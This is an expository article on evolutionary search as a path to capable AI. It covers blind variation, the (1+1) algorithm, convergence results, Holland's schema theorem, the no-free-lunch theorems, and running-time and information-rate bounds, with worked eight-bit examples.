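# Evolutionary search as a route to capable AI: what it guarantees and how it fails

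## What evolutionary search is and what makes it blind

In evolutionary search, a computer looks for good designs by making altered copies of one or more candidates, scoring each copy, keeping the better ones and starting again from those. Nobody needs to know why any of the designs work. Engineers have applied the method to jet engines and to the gaits of walking robots. Since the late 1940s, some researchers have also seen it as a route to artificial intelligence, because natural evolution produced human intelligence through a similar process.

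Whether evolution in a computer is real evolution or an imitation depends on the definition. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, under which evolution happens wherever replication, variation and differences in fitness occur together, in any material. Copying a data structure in memory then counts as replication, and random changes to the copy count as variation. For selection, a researcher can specify which traits to prefer, as a horse breeder does, or programs can compete for processor time or storage space with no stated target, which is closer to natural selection. Engineers mostly use the first approach.

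The *fitness function* gives each candidate a score, which determines whether it survives. For a legged robot, Lehman and colleagues suggest scoring the distance it walks before it falls. The *evaluator* is the program, simulator or physical test that computes the score. It can give misleading scores even when the fitness function measures exactly what the researcher cares about. For example, a simulator that models friction incorrectly can award long distances to gaits that would topple a real robot. A *variation operator* makes new candidates from old ones. It may change one candidate at random (mutation), combine parts of two (recombination, or crossover) or have a language model rewrite a program.

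### The simplest case: one parent, one child

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm is named for its one parent and one child. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) explains that theorists favour it because results for this simplest case often hold in a similar way for more complicated algorithms. As *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) describes it, the algorithm starts with a random string of bits and makes a copy, flipping each bit independently with some small probability. It replaces the old string if the new one scores at least as high, then repeats the process.

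Take a string of eight bits and let the score be the number of ones, a test problem that theorists call OneMax. With a flip probability of 1/8 per bit, mutation flips one bit per step on average. A run might begin like this:

| Step | Parent (score) | Bits flipped | Child (score) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01001100 (3) | 1st | 11001100 (4) | child replaces parent |
| 2 | 11001100 (4) | 2nd and 4th | 10011100 (4) | tie, child replaces parent |
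| 3 | 10011100 (4) | 5th | 10010100 (3) | parent stays |
| 4 | 10011100 (4) | none | 10011100 (4) | nothing changes |
| 5 | 10011100 (4) | 3rd and 8th | 10111101 (6) | child replaces parent |

Step 2 doesn't improve the score, but accepting ties lets the search move among candidates of equal score. Step 4 wastes an evaluation because mutation flips no bits. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives the chance of this as (1 − p)^n for n bits with flip probability p. Here it is (7/8)^8, or about 34%. Most practical implementations avoid the waste by drawing again or forcing one flip.

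Progress slows as the string improves. A parent with four ones has about a 27% chance of producing a better child. A parent with seven ones produces a better child only if mutation flips the remaining zero and nothing else, which happens with probability 1/8 × (7/8)^7, or about 5%. Progress on optimisation problems commonly slows like this near the best solution, which is why *Standard Steady State Genetic Algorithms Can Hillclimb Faster than Mutation-only Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017) recommends OneMax as a test.

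John Holland, who developed the genetic algorithm in the 1960s, pictured all possible strings as a landscape in *Genetic Algorithms* (1992), with poor strings in the valleys and the best string at the highest point. A full *fitness landscape* also includes the steps that variation can take from one candidate to another. A *local optimum* is a candidate that no small change improves, although better candidates exist elsewhere. The variation operator determines what counts as a small change.

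Suppose the fitness function still counts ones but gives the string 00000000 a special score of 9. The string 11111111, which scores 8, is now a local optimum because flipping any single bit lowers the score to 7. Mutation can get from there to 00000000 only by flipping all eight bits at once, which has a chance of about 1 in 16.8 million. If we add an operator that inverts whole strings, 00000000 is one step away. Adding the operator changes the landscape without changing the candidates or their scores.

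### What "blind" means

The word "blind" has caused decades of argument, much of it about whether scientists arrive at new hypotheses blindly. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings. Variation is *undirected* if the chance that a variant appears does not depend on whether it would be useful. It is *random* in a stronger sense if all variants are equally likely. It is *unjustified* if nobody knows in advance whether the variant is any good.

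Biologists use "blind" to mean undirected. Kronfeldner uses a formal test for directed mutation from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let u be the probability that A mutates to a, and v the probability that a mutates to A. Mutation is directed if u is greater than v and the reason is that a is fitter than A.

The eight-bit string shows why the word "because" matters. A faulty random-number generator might turn zeros into ones more often than ones into zeros. This would help on OneMax, but the mutation would still be undirected, since the fault would be the same if the score counted zeros. If a programmer built in the same bias because ones score higher, the mutation would be directed. Kronfeldner uses this distinction to correct the psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote in 1960 that under blind variation a correct trial is no more likely than an incorrect one. Undirected mutation does not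 require equal odds. Some regions of a genome mutate faster than others, and biologists still call those mutations undirected.

*Blind selection* combines this kind of variation with selection that uses only a candidate's score. In step 3 of the run above, the algorithm compares only the scores 4 and 3. It keeps no record that flipping the fifth bit lowered the score, and may flip it again in the next step. Past scores determine where the next trial starts, because every child comes from a parent that survived all earlier comparisons, but the change made to that parent is random.

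### Five methods, from random to directed

Variation can be more or less directed. Kronfeldner describes directedness as a coupling between the factors that produce variants and the factors that select them. This coupling can range from none to complete, and complete coupling would make selection unnecessary. *Creativity and Sightedness* (2015) proposes replacing the word "blindness" with its inverse, "sightedness", on a scale from 0 to 1.

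Random sampling ranks lowest on any such scale. It draws each candidate independently and ignores all earlier scores, so on eight-bit OneMax every attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of drawing the best string. Mutation with selection, as in the (1+1) algorithm, uses earlier scores to choose which candidate to change, but not how to change it.

*Evolution strategies* (ES) work on a vector of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does). The computer adds random noise to the vector many times, scores each noisy version, and moves the vector towards the versions that scored better. For example, if the vector has two numbers, and raising the first and lowering the second scores 5 while the opposite change scores 3, the update raises the first and lowers the second. Each sample of noise is as undirected as a mutation, but the update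 follows a direction of improvement estimated from many scores.

A language model that rewrites programs supplies another kind of information, learned from a great deal of existing code. Holland pointed out that randomly mutating the text of a program in FORTRAN, an early programming language, would usually produce no working program. A language model's edits far more often leave a program that runs. If the prompt also contains the parent program's score or error messages, the model's edits can target a particular weakness. This variation is directed by the biologists' standard, because edits that look useful are more likely to appear. It is still unjustified, so the evaluator has to decide whether each edit is an improvement.

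Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates the direction of improvement. If the eight bits could take any value between 0 and 1 and the score were their sum, the derivative of the score with respect to each value would be 1, so a single calculation would show that all eight should rise. The method requires a score that changes smoothly with the parameters. The calculated direction holds only for small steps, and a larger step can overshoot and worsen the score.

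It is debatable whether ES or the language model is better informed. ES uses only measurements of the fitness function. A language model may have no such measurements, but it can draw on code that people wrote for other purposes, and which of these helps more will depend on the problem. *The Principle of Blind Variation* traces all informed guessing back to earlier rounds of blind trial and error. That may be right about where knowledge comes from, but a search that uses the knowledge is not blind, because blindness depends on the information available when the search proposes a change.

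### How it differs from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards as it acts in an environment. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* explains that reinforcement learning can adjust the agent's policy (the rule that assigns an action to each situation) after every action, whereas an evolutionary algorithm scores the policy as a whole once the agent has finished.

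If an agent does badly because it turns left in one situation, reinforcement learning can lower its estimate of that one action. An evolutionary algorithm can only discard whole policies, so the ones that turn left there gradually die out. According to the chapter, the time and memory needed to learn situation by situation can grow linearly or polynomially with the number of situations, but they grow exponentially for a search over whole policies. The section *Evolutionary Algorithms* in a newer edition of the same textbook adds that evolution sometimes finds creative solutions that other methods miss.

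Researchers use evolution strategies and reinforcement learning on the same tasks, as the title of *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) suggests. The two differ less when a reward arrives only at the end of a long task. Even then, common reinforcement-learning methods use the record of individual actions to determine which parameters to change, while an evolution strategy uses only the total score.

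### The main families and the early hopes

Genetic algorithms keep a population of strings and cross them, for instance by taking each bit from either parent with probability 1/2, then mutate the results slightly. Genetic programming evolves programs, usually as trees of instructions whose branches can be swapped without breaking the grammar. Evolution strategies perturb vectors of numbers, as described above. In LLM-guided program evolution, a large language model generates the variations. For example, the model Gemini generates the mutations in AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, according to the website A History of AI.

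Strings of bits can encode behaviour as well as toy problems. Holland describes how Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest evolved strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players cooperates or defects, and a player who defects against a cooperator gains most. One round has four possible outcomes, so three rounds have 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 bits can hold one response to each. A strategy's fitness was its average payoff. The algorithm started from a small random population and soon found "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Later it found a variant that also exploited opponents who kept cooperating while the variant defected.

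The idea of reaching AI this way is about as old as the computer. In 1948 Alan Turing listed "genetical or evolutionary search" among the kinds of search that he thought make up intellectual activity (quoted in Langdon, *Genetic Programming entries for Alan M Turing*). Turing (1950) estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to write by hand a program able to pass for a human in conversation. He proposed instead to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, trying one design after another. The structure of the machine would correspond to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Turing expected this to go faster than evolution, partly because the experimenter could trace the cause of a weakness and think of a change to fix it, which makes the variation directed by Kronfeldner's definition.

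Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, ran something much closer to the (1+1) algorithm. Their candidates were finite-state machines, which read a symbol, emit a symbol and move to another internal state. One parent produced one randomly mutated offspring, and whichever machine scored better on the data so far became the next parent. The task was prediction, which they regarded as a prerequisite of purposeful behaviour, though it was very far from general intelligence. On a sequence made up of four symbols and generated by a machine driven by random noise, the evolved predictors were right 51.5% of the time after 160 predictions, compared with 25% for uniform guessing. With access to the noise as well, they reached 80%.

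The approach was attractive for two reasons. First, it needs no theory of intelligence, only a way to recognise better performance. Holland wrote that natural selection removes the hurdle of specifying all the features of a problem in advance. He gave the example of sorting, where a program can be scored by checking that each number in its output is larger than the one before. A program that outputs nothing would also pass this check. Second, human minds came from a process without foresight, which shows that such a process can produce intelligence. It is harder to say how much this proves about what engineers could do with finite computers.

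Claims about the power of evolutionary search include guarantees and typical running times. A *guarantee* is a theorem that the search will eventually reach a best candidate. The (1+1) algorithm has one for every eight-bit problem, because a single mutation step has a nonzero chance of turning any string into any other. A *typical running time* is the average number of evaluations the search needs on some class of problems. On OneMax, it grows roughly as n log n for strings of n bits. A search with a guarantee can still be much slower than checking every candidate. In the altered problem, where 00000000 scores 9, a search starting from 11111111 is certain to succeed but takes 16.8 million steps on average, while checking all 256 strings would take only 256 evaluations.

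A *record of successes* is weaker evidence than either, though often more vivid. Lehman and colleagues present 32 first-hand anecdotes of surprising results. The organisers chose them from 90 submissions and call the collection "greatest hits". Such a selection can show that evolutionary search has produced remarkable things, but not how many runs produced nothing worth reporting.

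## What can be guaranteed: convergence and the no-free-lunch theorems

The (1+1) algorithm's guarantee on eight-bit strings extends to a large family of evolutionary algorithms if mutation can turn any candidate into any other and the algorithm never loses the best candidate it has found. Rudolph (1994) proved this for genetic algorithms on bit strings in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*. By his definition, an algorithm *converges to the global optimum* if the probability that its population contains a best possible candidate tends to 1 as the number of generations grows without limit.

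### Why the search succeeds in the end

Rudolph's proof uses Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one, but a shorter argument shows the main idea. Suppose mutation flips each of n bits independently with a probability p of at most 1/2. If the parent differs from the best string in H positions, mutation produces the best string with probability p^H × (1 − p)^(n − H). This probability is smallest when all n positions differ, where it equals q = p^n.

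Every step then fails with probability at most 1 − q, whatever happened before, so t steps in a row fail with probability at most (1 − q)^t. Since q is greater than zero, this bound shrinks towards zero as t grows. The algorithm keeps the best string once it finds it, so the probability of holding it tends to 1.

With eight bits and a flip probability of 1/8, q is 1 in 16.8 million, and the bound on the chance of failure drops below 1% only after about 77 million steps. Random sampling has the same guarantee in the limit and a far better bound, since 1,177 draws from the 256 strings bring the chance of failure below 1%. The (1+1) algorithm is much faster than its bound on an easy problem such as OneMax, but the proof gives the same bound for easy and hard problems.

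The proof doesn't use selection either. An algorithm that always bred from its worst string, and stored the best one separately, would also converge. Rudolph writes that the result has no practical interest, because a computer can list every candidate in a finite space in finite time. He considers how long a search takes to be the more practical question.

Both conditions are necessary for the general result. If mutation always flips exactly one bit, a search that never accepts a lower score cannot leave 11111111 in the altered problem, where 00000000 scores 9. Holland's original genetic algorithm does not meet the other condition.

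### Losing the best candidate

The *canonical* genetic algorithm crosses and mutates a population, then draws the next generation from the results, giving each string a chance proportional to its score. It keeps no separate copy of the best string found so far. Rudolph proved that if scores are positive and not all equal, the algorithm never converges to the best possible string, whatever the starting population, crossover operator or fitness function. Mutation can turn any population into any other in a single generation, so in the long run every population has a positive probability, including those that lack the best possible string. The probability that the population contains that string therefore settles below 1.

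If a population consists of ten copies of 11111111 and each bit has a 1/8 chance of flipping, each copy has a 34% chance of surviving mutation unchanged, and the chance that mutation alters all ten is about 1.5%. The best string is then lost until mutation or crossover produces it again. According to Rudolph, the algorithm loses and rediscovers the optimum infinitely often.

The canonical algorithm still reaches the optimum after a finite time on average, so recording the best string seen so far is enough to guarantee convergence. Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* extends the convergence result to arbitrary search spaces for algorithms whose selection always keeps the best member.

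Some algorithms without that safeguard also converge, under conditions Rudolph gives in *Convergence of Non-Elitist Strategies*. But changing how the canonical algorithm rescales its scores doesn't always make it converge. *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* covers several common rescaling methods, as well as mutation rates that follow a schedule. As long as the mutation rate stays above some positive floor, these algorithms don't converge to a population made up only of optimal members.

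### Holland's schema theorem

Holland's own theorem about genetic algorithms concerns templates. A *schema* fixes the bits at some positions and leaves the others open. With # for an open position, 11###### matches the 64 eight-bit strings that begin with two ones. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, illustrates genetic search as a way of sampling such sets of strings, also known as hyperplanes. The schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many members of the next generation will match a schema:

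expected matches next ≥ matches now × (average score of matching strings ÷ average score of population) × (1 − c) × (1 − m)

Here c and m are upper limits on the probability that crossover and mutation break a match. Suppose that four of ten strings match 11######, and that these four have an average score of 5 while the whole population has an average of 4. Suppose also that c is 10% and that each bit flips with a probability of 1%. Both fixed bits then survive mutation with a probability of about 98%, and the bound is 4.4 matches. Above-average schemata with few fixed bits tend to spread this way, which seems to explain why genetic algorithms work.

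But the theorem doesn't guarantee progress. With a flip probability of 1/8, the bound in the same example falls to 3.4, fewer than the four matches already present. Rudolph applies the theorem to the best string, treated as a schema with no open positions. If all n members of the population are copies of that string, the ratio of averages is 1 and the bound is below n, so the theorem doesn't even guarantee that the copies will remain.

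A high expected number of copies of the optimum isn't enough either. A population could average one copy per generation and still lack the optimum in half of all generations, if it held two copies in each of the others.

The theorem also covers only one generation at a time. The averages depend on which strings are present, so a schema that scores above average in this generation may not do so in the next. And an above-average schema may exclude the best string. In the altered problem, the strings beginning with 1 average 4.5 over the whole space, while those beginning with 0 average about 3.6, although the best string is 00000000. The same holds at each of the eight positions, so selection favours ones everywhere. Rudolph notes that Holland designed the algorithm for a different purpose, which was to divide trials among options with uncertain and possibly changing rewards while keeping the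 expected loss as low as possible.

The inequality holds for any positive fitness function, even one with randomly assigned scores, so it cannot show that a genetic algorithm will outperform another search method.

### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) compare search methods across all possible fitness functions. They assume that the sets of candidates and scores are finite, that a search never scores the same candidate twice, and that it chooses the next candidate using only the candidates already scored and their scores. Its performance can be any quantity calculated from the sequence of scores.

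Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem as follows, for any two searches a and b, any number of evaluations m up to the number of candidates, any performance measure c and any value k:

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Both sums run over all functions f. Y(f, m, a) is the sequence of m scores that search a obtains on f, and δ equals 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the functions on which its search achieves performance k. By the theorem, the two counts are equal for every k, so the two searches also have the same average performance over all functions.

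An example with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. Each scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. A *fixed search* tests A, B and C in that order. An *adaptive search* tests C first, then B and then A if C scored 1, or A and then B if C scored 0.

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed search obtains | Evaluations to first 1 | Adaptive search obtains | Evaluations to first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
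| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | never | 0, 0, 0 | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Each search obtains every possible sequence of scores exactly once. The search rule and the sequence are enough to reconstruct the function, because the rule selects the first candidate, uses its score to select the second, and so on. Different functions therefore produce different sequences. Since there are eight functions and eight possible sequences, each sequence occurs once under any rule, and any measure calculated from the sequences has the same distribution under every rule. If a search stops after one or two evaluations, each shorter sequence comes from the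 same number of functions, whatever the rule.

Two searches with equal averages can still differ on individual functions. The fixed search is faster on three functions, each time by one evaluation. The adaptive search is faster on only two, by two evaluations on one and by one on the other. Wolpert and Macready call this kind of asymmetry a "head-to-head" distinction. On average, though, neither search gains from its design. The same is true of hill climbing, random search and even hill descending when the goal is to find the highest score.

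The no-free-lunch theorem applies to evolutionary algorithms only if they skip candidates they have already scored, which a database of past candidates makes possible. An ordinary (1+1) algorithm wastes evaluations on repeats and can do worse than the average shared by all algorithms that never repeat a candidate. The theorem does not cover methods that use more than scores, such as branch and bound, which evaluates partial solutions to rule out whole groups of complete ones. It also does not account for the computing time a search spends choosing its next candidate.

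### Real problems are not an average over all functions

When all functions have equal weight, past scores carry no information about candidates not yet tested. Four of the eight functions in the table give A a score of 1, and two of those four also give B a score of 1. The probability that B scores 1 is therefore still one half after A's score is known.

Almost all functions in such an average have no pattern, whereas engineers rarely need to optimise a function without one. There are 2^256 ways to give each eight-bit string a score of 0 or 1, but fewer than 2^100 computer programs are shorter than 100 bits. At most about one function in 10^47 can therefore be described by such a short program.

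The theorem does hold for some smaller collections of functions. Igel and Toussaint show that, when all functions in a collection are equally likely, it holds if and only if the collection is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives a function in the collection. The three functions in the table with exactly one score of 1 form such a collection, and both searches need two evaluations on average to find the 1. If we remove the function in which C scores 1, the collection is no longer closed, and the fixed search needs 1.5 evaluations on average while the adaptive search needs 2.5.

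If the functions have unequal probabilities, the condition is that two functions must be equally likely whenever one is a shuffling of the other. Igel and Toussaint show that a randomly chosen probability distribution has no chance of meeting it. Closed collections are also rare. With eight candidates and two possible scores, only 511 of the roughly 10^77 possible collections are closed.

Closed collections are rare, but the problems people care about might still form one. Igel and Toussaint therefore consider restrictions that real problems plausibly obey. One is that neighbouring candidates never differ in score by the full range between best and worst. The collection of problems that obey this restriction isn't closed, because shuffling the scores could put a best candidate next to a worst one. A collection also isn't closed if its problems are limited to fewer local optima than the largest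 possible number.

*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, for functions on the real numbers, the no-free-lunch result holds only in a few extreme cases. But computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so the theorem for finite search spaces still applies to their searches.

None of this shows that evolutionary search is the method that benefits. If we remove the function in which A has the only 1, instead of the one in which C has it, the adaptive search needs fewer evaluations, 2 against 2.5. Wolpert and Macready argued that structure in a problem justifies an algorithm only if someone knows the structure and chooses the algorithm to match. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) restates the theorem for an average over all probability distributions of problems, and again no algorithm does better than any other.

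His argument is sound, but it gives no reason to think all such distributions are equally plausible descriptions of the world. It does imply that success on a few test problems is weak evidence about performance on different ones. Likewise, in experiments with language-model-guided search, no method performed best on every problem.

### Does simplicity rescue general-purpose search?

One reply is that the world favours simple patterns. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a function is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) give each function a weight proportional to 2^−K. A function whose shortest program is 10 bits long then has 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. They argue that this weighting is natural if an unknown computer program generated the function.

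Under these weights, some searches beat others once the search space is large enough. But the average number of evaluations needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, for every possible search. The reason is the "needle in a haystack", a function that is 1 at a single candidate and 0 everywhere else. It is simple because a program only has to specify the needle's position, which takes about 20 bits for a million candidates. But each 0 rules out only the candidate just evaluated, so a search needs about half a million evaluations on average when all positions are equally likely.

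Because these functions are simple, they keep a fixed share of the total weight however large the space becomes, and that share alone makes the average grow. The share may be extremely small, and Everitt and colleagues warn against interpreting the result too pessimistically. But it does establish that a simple function is not necessarily easy to search.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that real data are simple in this sense. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the size that random labels would require. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with no meaningful spatial structure, and networks designed for vision still predicted well from them. Even language models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences. Goldblum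 and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are not directly relevant to building models for the real world.

The evidence from Goldblum and colleagues concerns supervised learning, in which a model predicts labels for new examples, and doesn't carry over directly to search. If one of 256 strings is the needle, a model that always predicts 0 is right 99.6% of the time but doesn't help find the needle. Wolpert had already objected that earlier arguments from simplicity assume a particular distribution of problems, which is consistent with his theorem. He is right, but Goldblum and colleagues give empirical grounds for that assumption in learning. For search, the evidence would have to show that candidates' scores help predict where better candidates lie.

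### What a useful guarantee must assume

Guaranteeing that a search will finish in a useful time requires knowing how scores relate to the steps that variation takes. In OneMax, flipping a single bit can improve any string except the best one. With eight bits, each step of the (1+1) algorithm therefore has at least a 4.9% chance of improving the score until the search finds the best string. The score can improve at most eight times, so the search takes at most about 163 steps on average, compared with the upper bound of 16.8 million from the argument that assumed nothing about the scores.

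If we shuffle the OneMax scores at random among the 256 strings, the number of strings with each score stays the same, and the search still converges in the limit. But a string with a high score is no longer likely to have a better neighbour, and the 163-step bound no longer holds.

Limiting the steepness of the landscape doesn't restore the bound, because a gentle slope can lead to the wrong peak. The search needs a chain of improvements from the candidates it is likely to hold to one that is good enough, with a reasonable chance of making each step. If the chain has gaps, the operator must have a non-negligible probability of crossing them, or the algorithm must accept temporary losses. Anyone can check this condition by hand for eight bits, but nobody has proved that it holds for programs or neural networks scored on general competence. The case for evolving them therefore has to rest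 on experiments and the example of biology.

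## How long evolutionary search takes: running times and limits on information

On strings of 100 bits, the (1+1) algorithm takes about 1,070 steps with one scoring rule and about 2 × 10^30 with another, although each rule has a single best string. The rules differ in how often a random change improves the score. The average running times below assume a random starting string and, unless stated otherwise, a flip probability of 1/n for each of the n bits.

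### Four landscapes

On OneMax, which counts ones, a string with z zeros improves whenever mutation flips one of those zeros and nothing else. For any particular zero this has probability (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1), which is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. The chance of an improvement is therefore at least z/(en), and the average wait is at most en/z steps. Adding the waits from z = n down to z = 1 gives en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). The sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of n, so the running time is at most of order n log n. Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, compares this to collecting coupons of n colours at random, where the last few missing colours take the longest. ("Drift" in that title means expected progress per step, not change by chance.)

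The (1+1) algorithm can't do much better than this on any landscape with a single best string. Every bit that starts out wrong has to flip at least once, which takes about n ln n steps. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (Doerr and Kötzing, 2021) notes that this argument doesn't depend on how the other strings score.

Hwang and Witt (2019), in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, give a much more precise formula for OneMax, with an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows:

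en ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2) ln n + 0.598

For 100 bits this comes to about 1,069 steps. The formula also holds if the score counts matches with a hidden string instead of counting ones, so the search finds one string among 1.3 × 10^30 in roughly a thousand evaluations. Its random changes still waste many of those evaluations. Flipping exactly one random bit per step takes about 449 steps on average, and flipping each bit once in order, keeping the flips that help, takes at most 101 evaluations.

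The test problem LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero, so 11101111 scores 3. To improve a string of length n with score i, mutation has to flip the first zero and leave the i ones before it unchanged, which has probability (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^i. Each improvement therefore takes between n and en steps on average, and at most n improvements are needed, so the average running time is at most of order n².

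The search gets some of the bits for free. Bits after the first zero don't affect the score, so they stay random, and each is equally likely to be a one or a zero when the search reaches it. Doerr and Kötzing use this to show that the search visits each score below n with probability exactly 1/2. Halving the sum of the waits gives the exact running time, which Kötzing and Witt (2020), in *Improved Fixed-Budget Results via Drift Analysis*, write as:

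(n² − n)/2 × ((1 + 1/(n − 1))^n − 1)

For 100 bits, the running time on LeadingOnes is about 8,573 steps, which matches the value of 0.8573n² in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*. On both LeadingOnes and OneMax, a single flip can improve any string except the best one. But flipping any incorrect bit improves the string on OneMax, while only flipping the first incorrect bit does so on LeadingOnes. With 1,000 bits, the running time is about 16,900 steps on OneMax and 859,000 on LeadingOnes.

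The search takes far longer when the landscape has a gap. Suppose the score rises with the number of ones up to 95, drops sharply for strings with 96 to 99 ones, and is highest for 100 ones. The search reaches 95 ones in at most about 600 steps on average. Mutation then has to flip all five remaining zeros at once and nothing else, which has probability (1/100)^5 × (99/100)^95, so the average wait is about 26 billion steps. The common approximation e × n^5 gives 27 billion.

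Keeping several good strings doesn't remove this wait. According to *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020), a population that always keeps its best members still needs at least n^k evaluations to cross a gap of k bits at the usual mutation rate, unless k is very large. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* identifies a flip probability of 5/100 as roughly the best fixed rate for this gap. That rate cuts the wait to about 418 million steps, but choosing it requires knowing how wide the gap is.

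In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, all strings but one score the same, so the search accepts every change and wanders at random until it finds the needle. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, derive the exact average for any flip probability p:

Σ C(n, j) / (1 − (1 − 2p)^j), summed over j from 1 to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n positions. With p = 1/n and large n, the total is about 1.58 × 2^n. Random sampling needs 2^n draws on average. The extra factor of 1.58 is consistent with the roughly 37% of mutations that flip no bits.

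| Scoring rule | Order of growth | Average steps for 100 bits | Time at 1,000 evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | n log n | 1,070 | 1 second |
| LeadingOnes | n² | 8,570 | 9 seconds |
| Gap of five bits | n^5 | 26 billion | 10 months |
| Needle in a haystack | 2^n | 2 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^19 years |

All four landscapes contain the same 2^100 strings, so the number of candidates is a poor guide to difficulty. These running times are averages over the algorithm's random choices on particular functions, not worst cases. Runs rarely cross the gap much sooner than average, since the chance of crossing it within the first 1% of the average wait is about 1%.

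These running times measure how long the search takes to find the best string, but engineers often settle for less. On OneMax, a bound from Kötzing and Witt implies that the search has at least 92 ones on average after 500 steps. In the problem with the gap, someone satisfied with 95 ones could stop after about 600 steps without noticing the gap.

*Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* reports that many practitioners consider runtime theory useless, partly because they turn to evolutionary search when a problem is too complicated to analyse. That is a good reason not to use the formulas to forecast running times for programs or neural networks, but it doesn't mean that gaps in their fitness landscapes are any quicker to cross.

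### How much information selection provides

One bit of information is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one string among 2^100 takes 100 bits. Each step of the (1+1) algorithm answers one yes-or-no question, whether to keep the child, so it gives at most one bit.

The answer usually gives much less than one bit of information, because it is predictable. If a child has a 1% chance of improving on its parent, learning whether it does gives only 0.08 bits on average. Dividing 100 bits by the running times gives about 0.09 bits per step on OneMax, 0.012 on LeadingOnes and four billionths of a bit on the problem with the gap.

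Scoring more children provides more information, but with diminishing returns. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive to reproduce. This is 3 bits of selection, because 16 must be halved three times to leave 2. A fourth bit would require 32 children.

In *Rate of Information Acquisition by a Species Subjected to Natural Selection* (1999), the physicist David MacKay examined whether a whole species can gain more than a few bits of information per generation. In his model, the fitness function is OneMax on a genome of G bits. N parents have 2N children, and the fitter half become the next parents. Without recombination, each child is a copy of one parent with a few random bit flips. With recombination, each couple has four children, and each child takes every bit from one parent or the other with equal probability.

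Without recombination, a higher mutation rate increases the variation that selection acts on. But it also lowers average fitness once most bits are ones, because most flips are then harmful. At the mutation rate that best balances these effects, the population gains roughly 1/(8d) ones per generation, where d is the proportion of ones minus one half. The gain is 1.25 ones per generation when 60% of the bits are ones, and about 0.25 when nearly all are. MacKay's measure of information is zero for a random population and G bits for a perfect one, so each added one counts as about two bits. The population therefore gains on the order of one bit per generation.

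With recombination, the population gains about 0.62 × √(G × f × (1 − f)) ones per generation, where G is the number of bits in the genome and f is the proportion that are ones. For a genome of 10,000 bits, half of them ones, this is about 31 ones per generation. The population needs about 250 generations to go from half ones to all ones, compared with roughly 10,000 without recombination.

Recombination speeds up the gain of information because a child can inherit useful mutations from both parents. Without it, useful mutations in different individuals compete, and the descendants of one individual eventually replace those of the other. Selection can supply enough information for the faster rate because it acts on many individuals at once. Choosing 1,000 survivors from 2,000 children can provide almost 2,000 bits, far more than the 60 or so that the population gains.

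Recombination also maintains variation in fitness, which selection needs. *information geometry 16* derives the general result that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness, though it uses a different measure of learning from MacKay's.

MacKay's result depends on three favourable assumptions: each bit adds to fitness independently of the others, recombination separates neighbouring bits freely, and the population is large enough not to lose many useful bits by chance. Real genes interact, and neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together.

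Fewer generations also don't necessarily mean less computing. With 1,000 parents and 2,000 children per generation, 250 generations require about 500,000 evaluations. The (1+1) algorithm solves OneMax with 10,000 bits in about 231,000 evaluations, according to Hwang and Witt's formula. The population's main advantage is that many computers can score its children at the same time.

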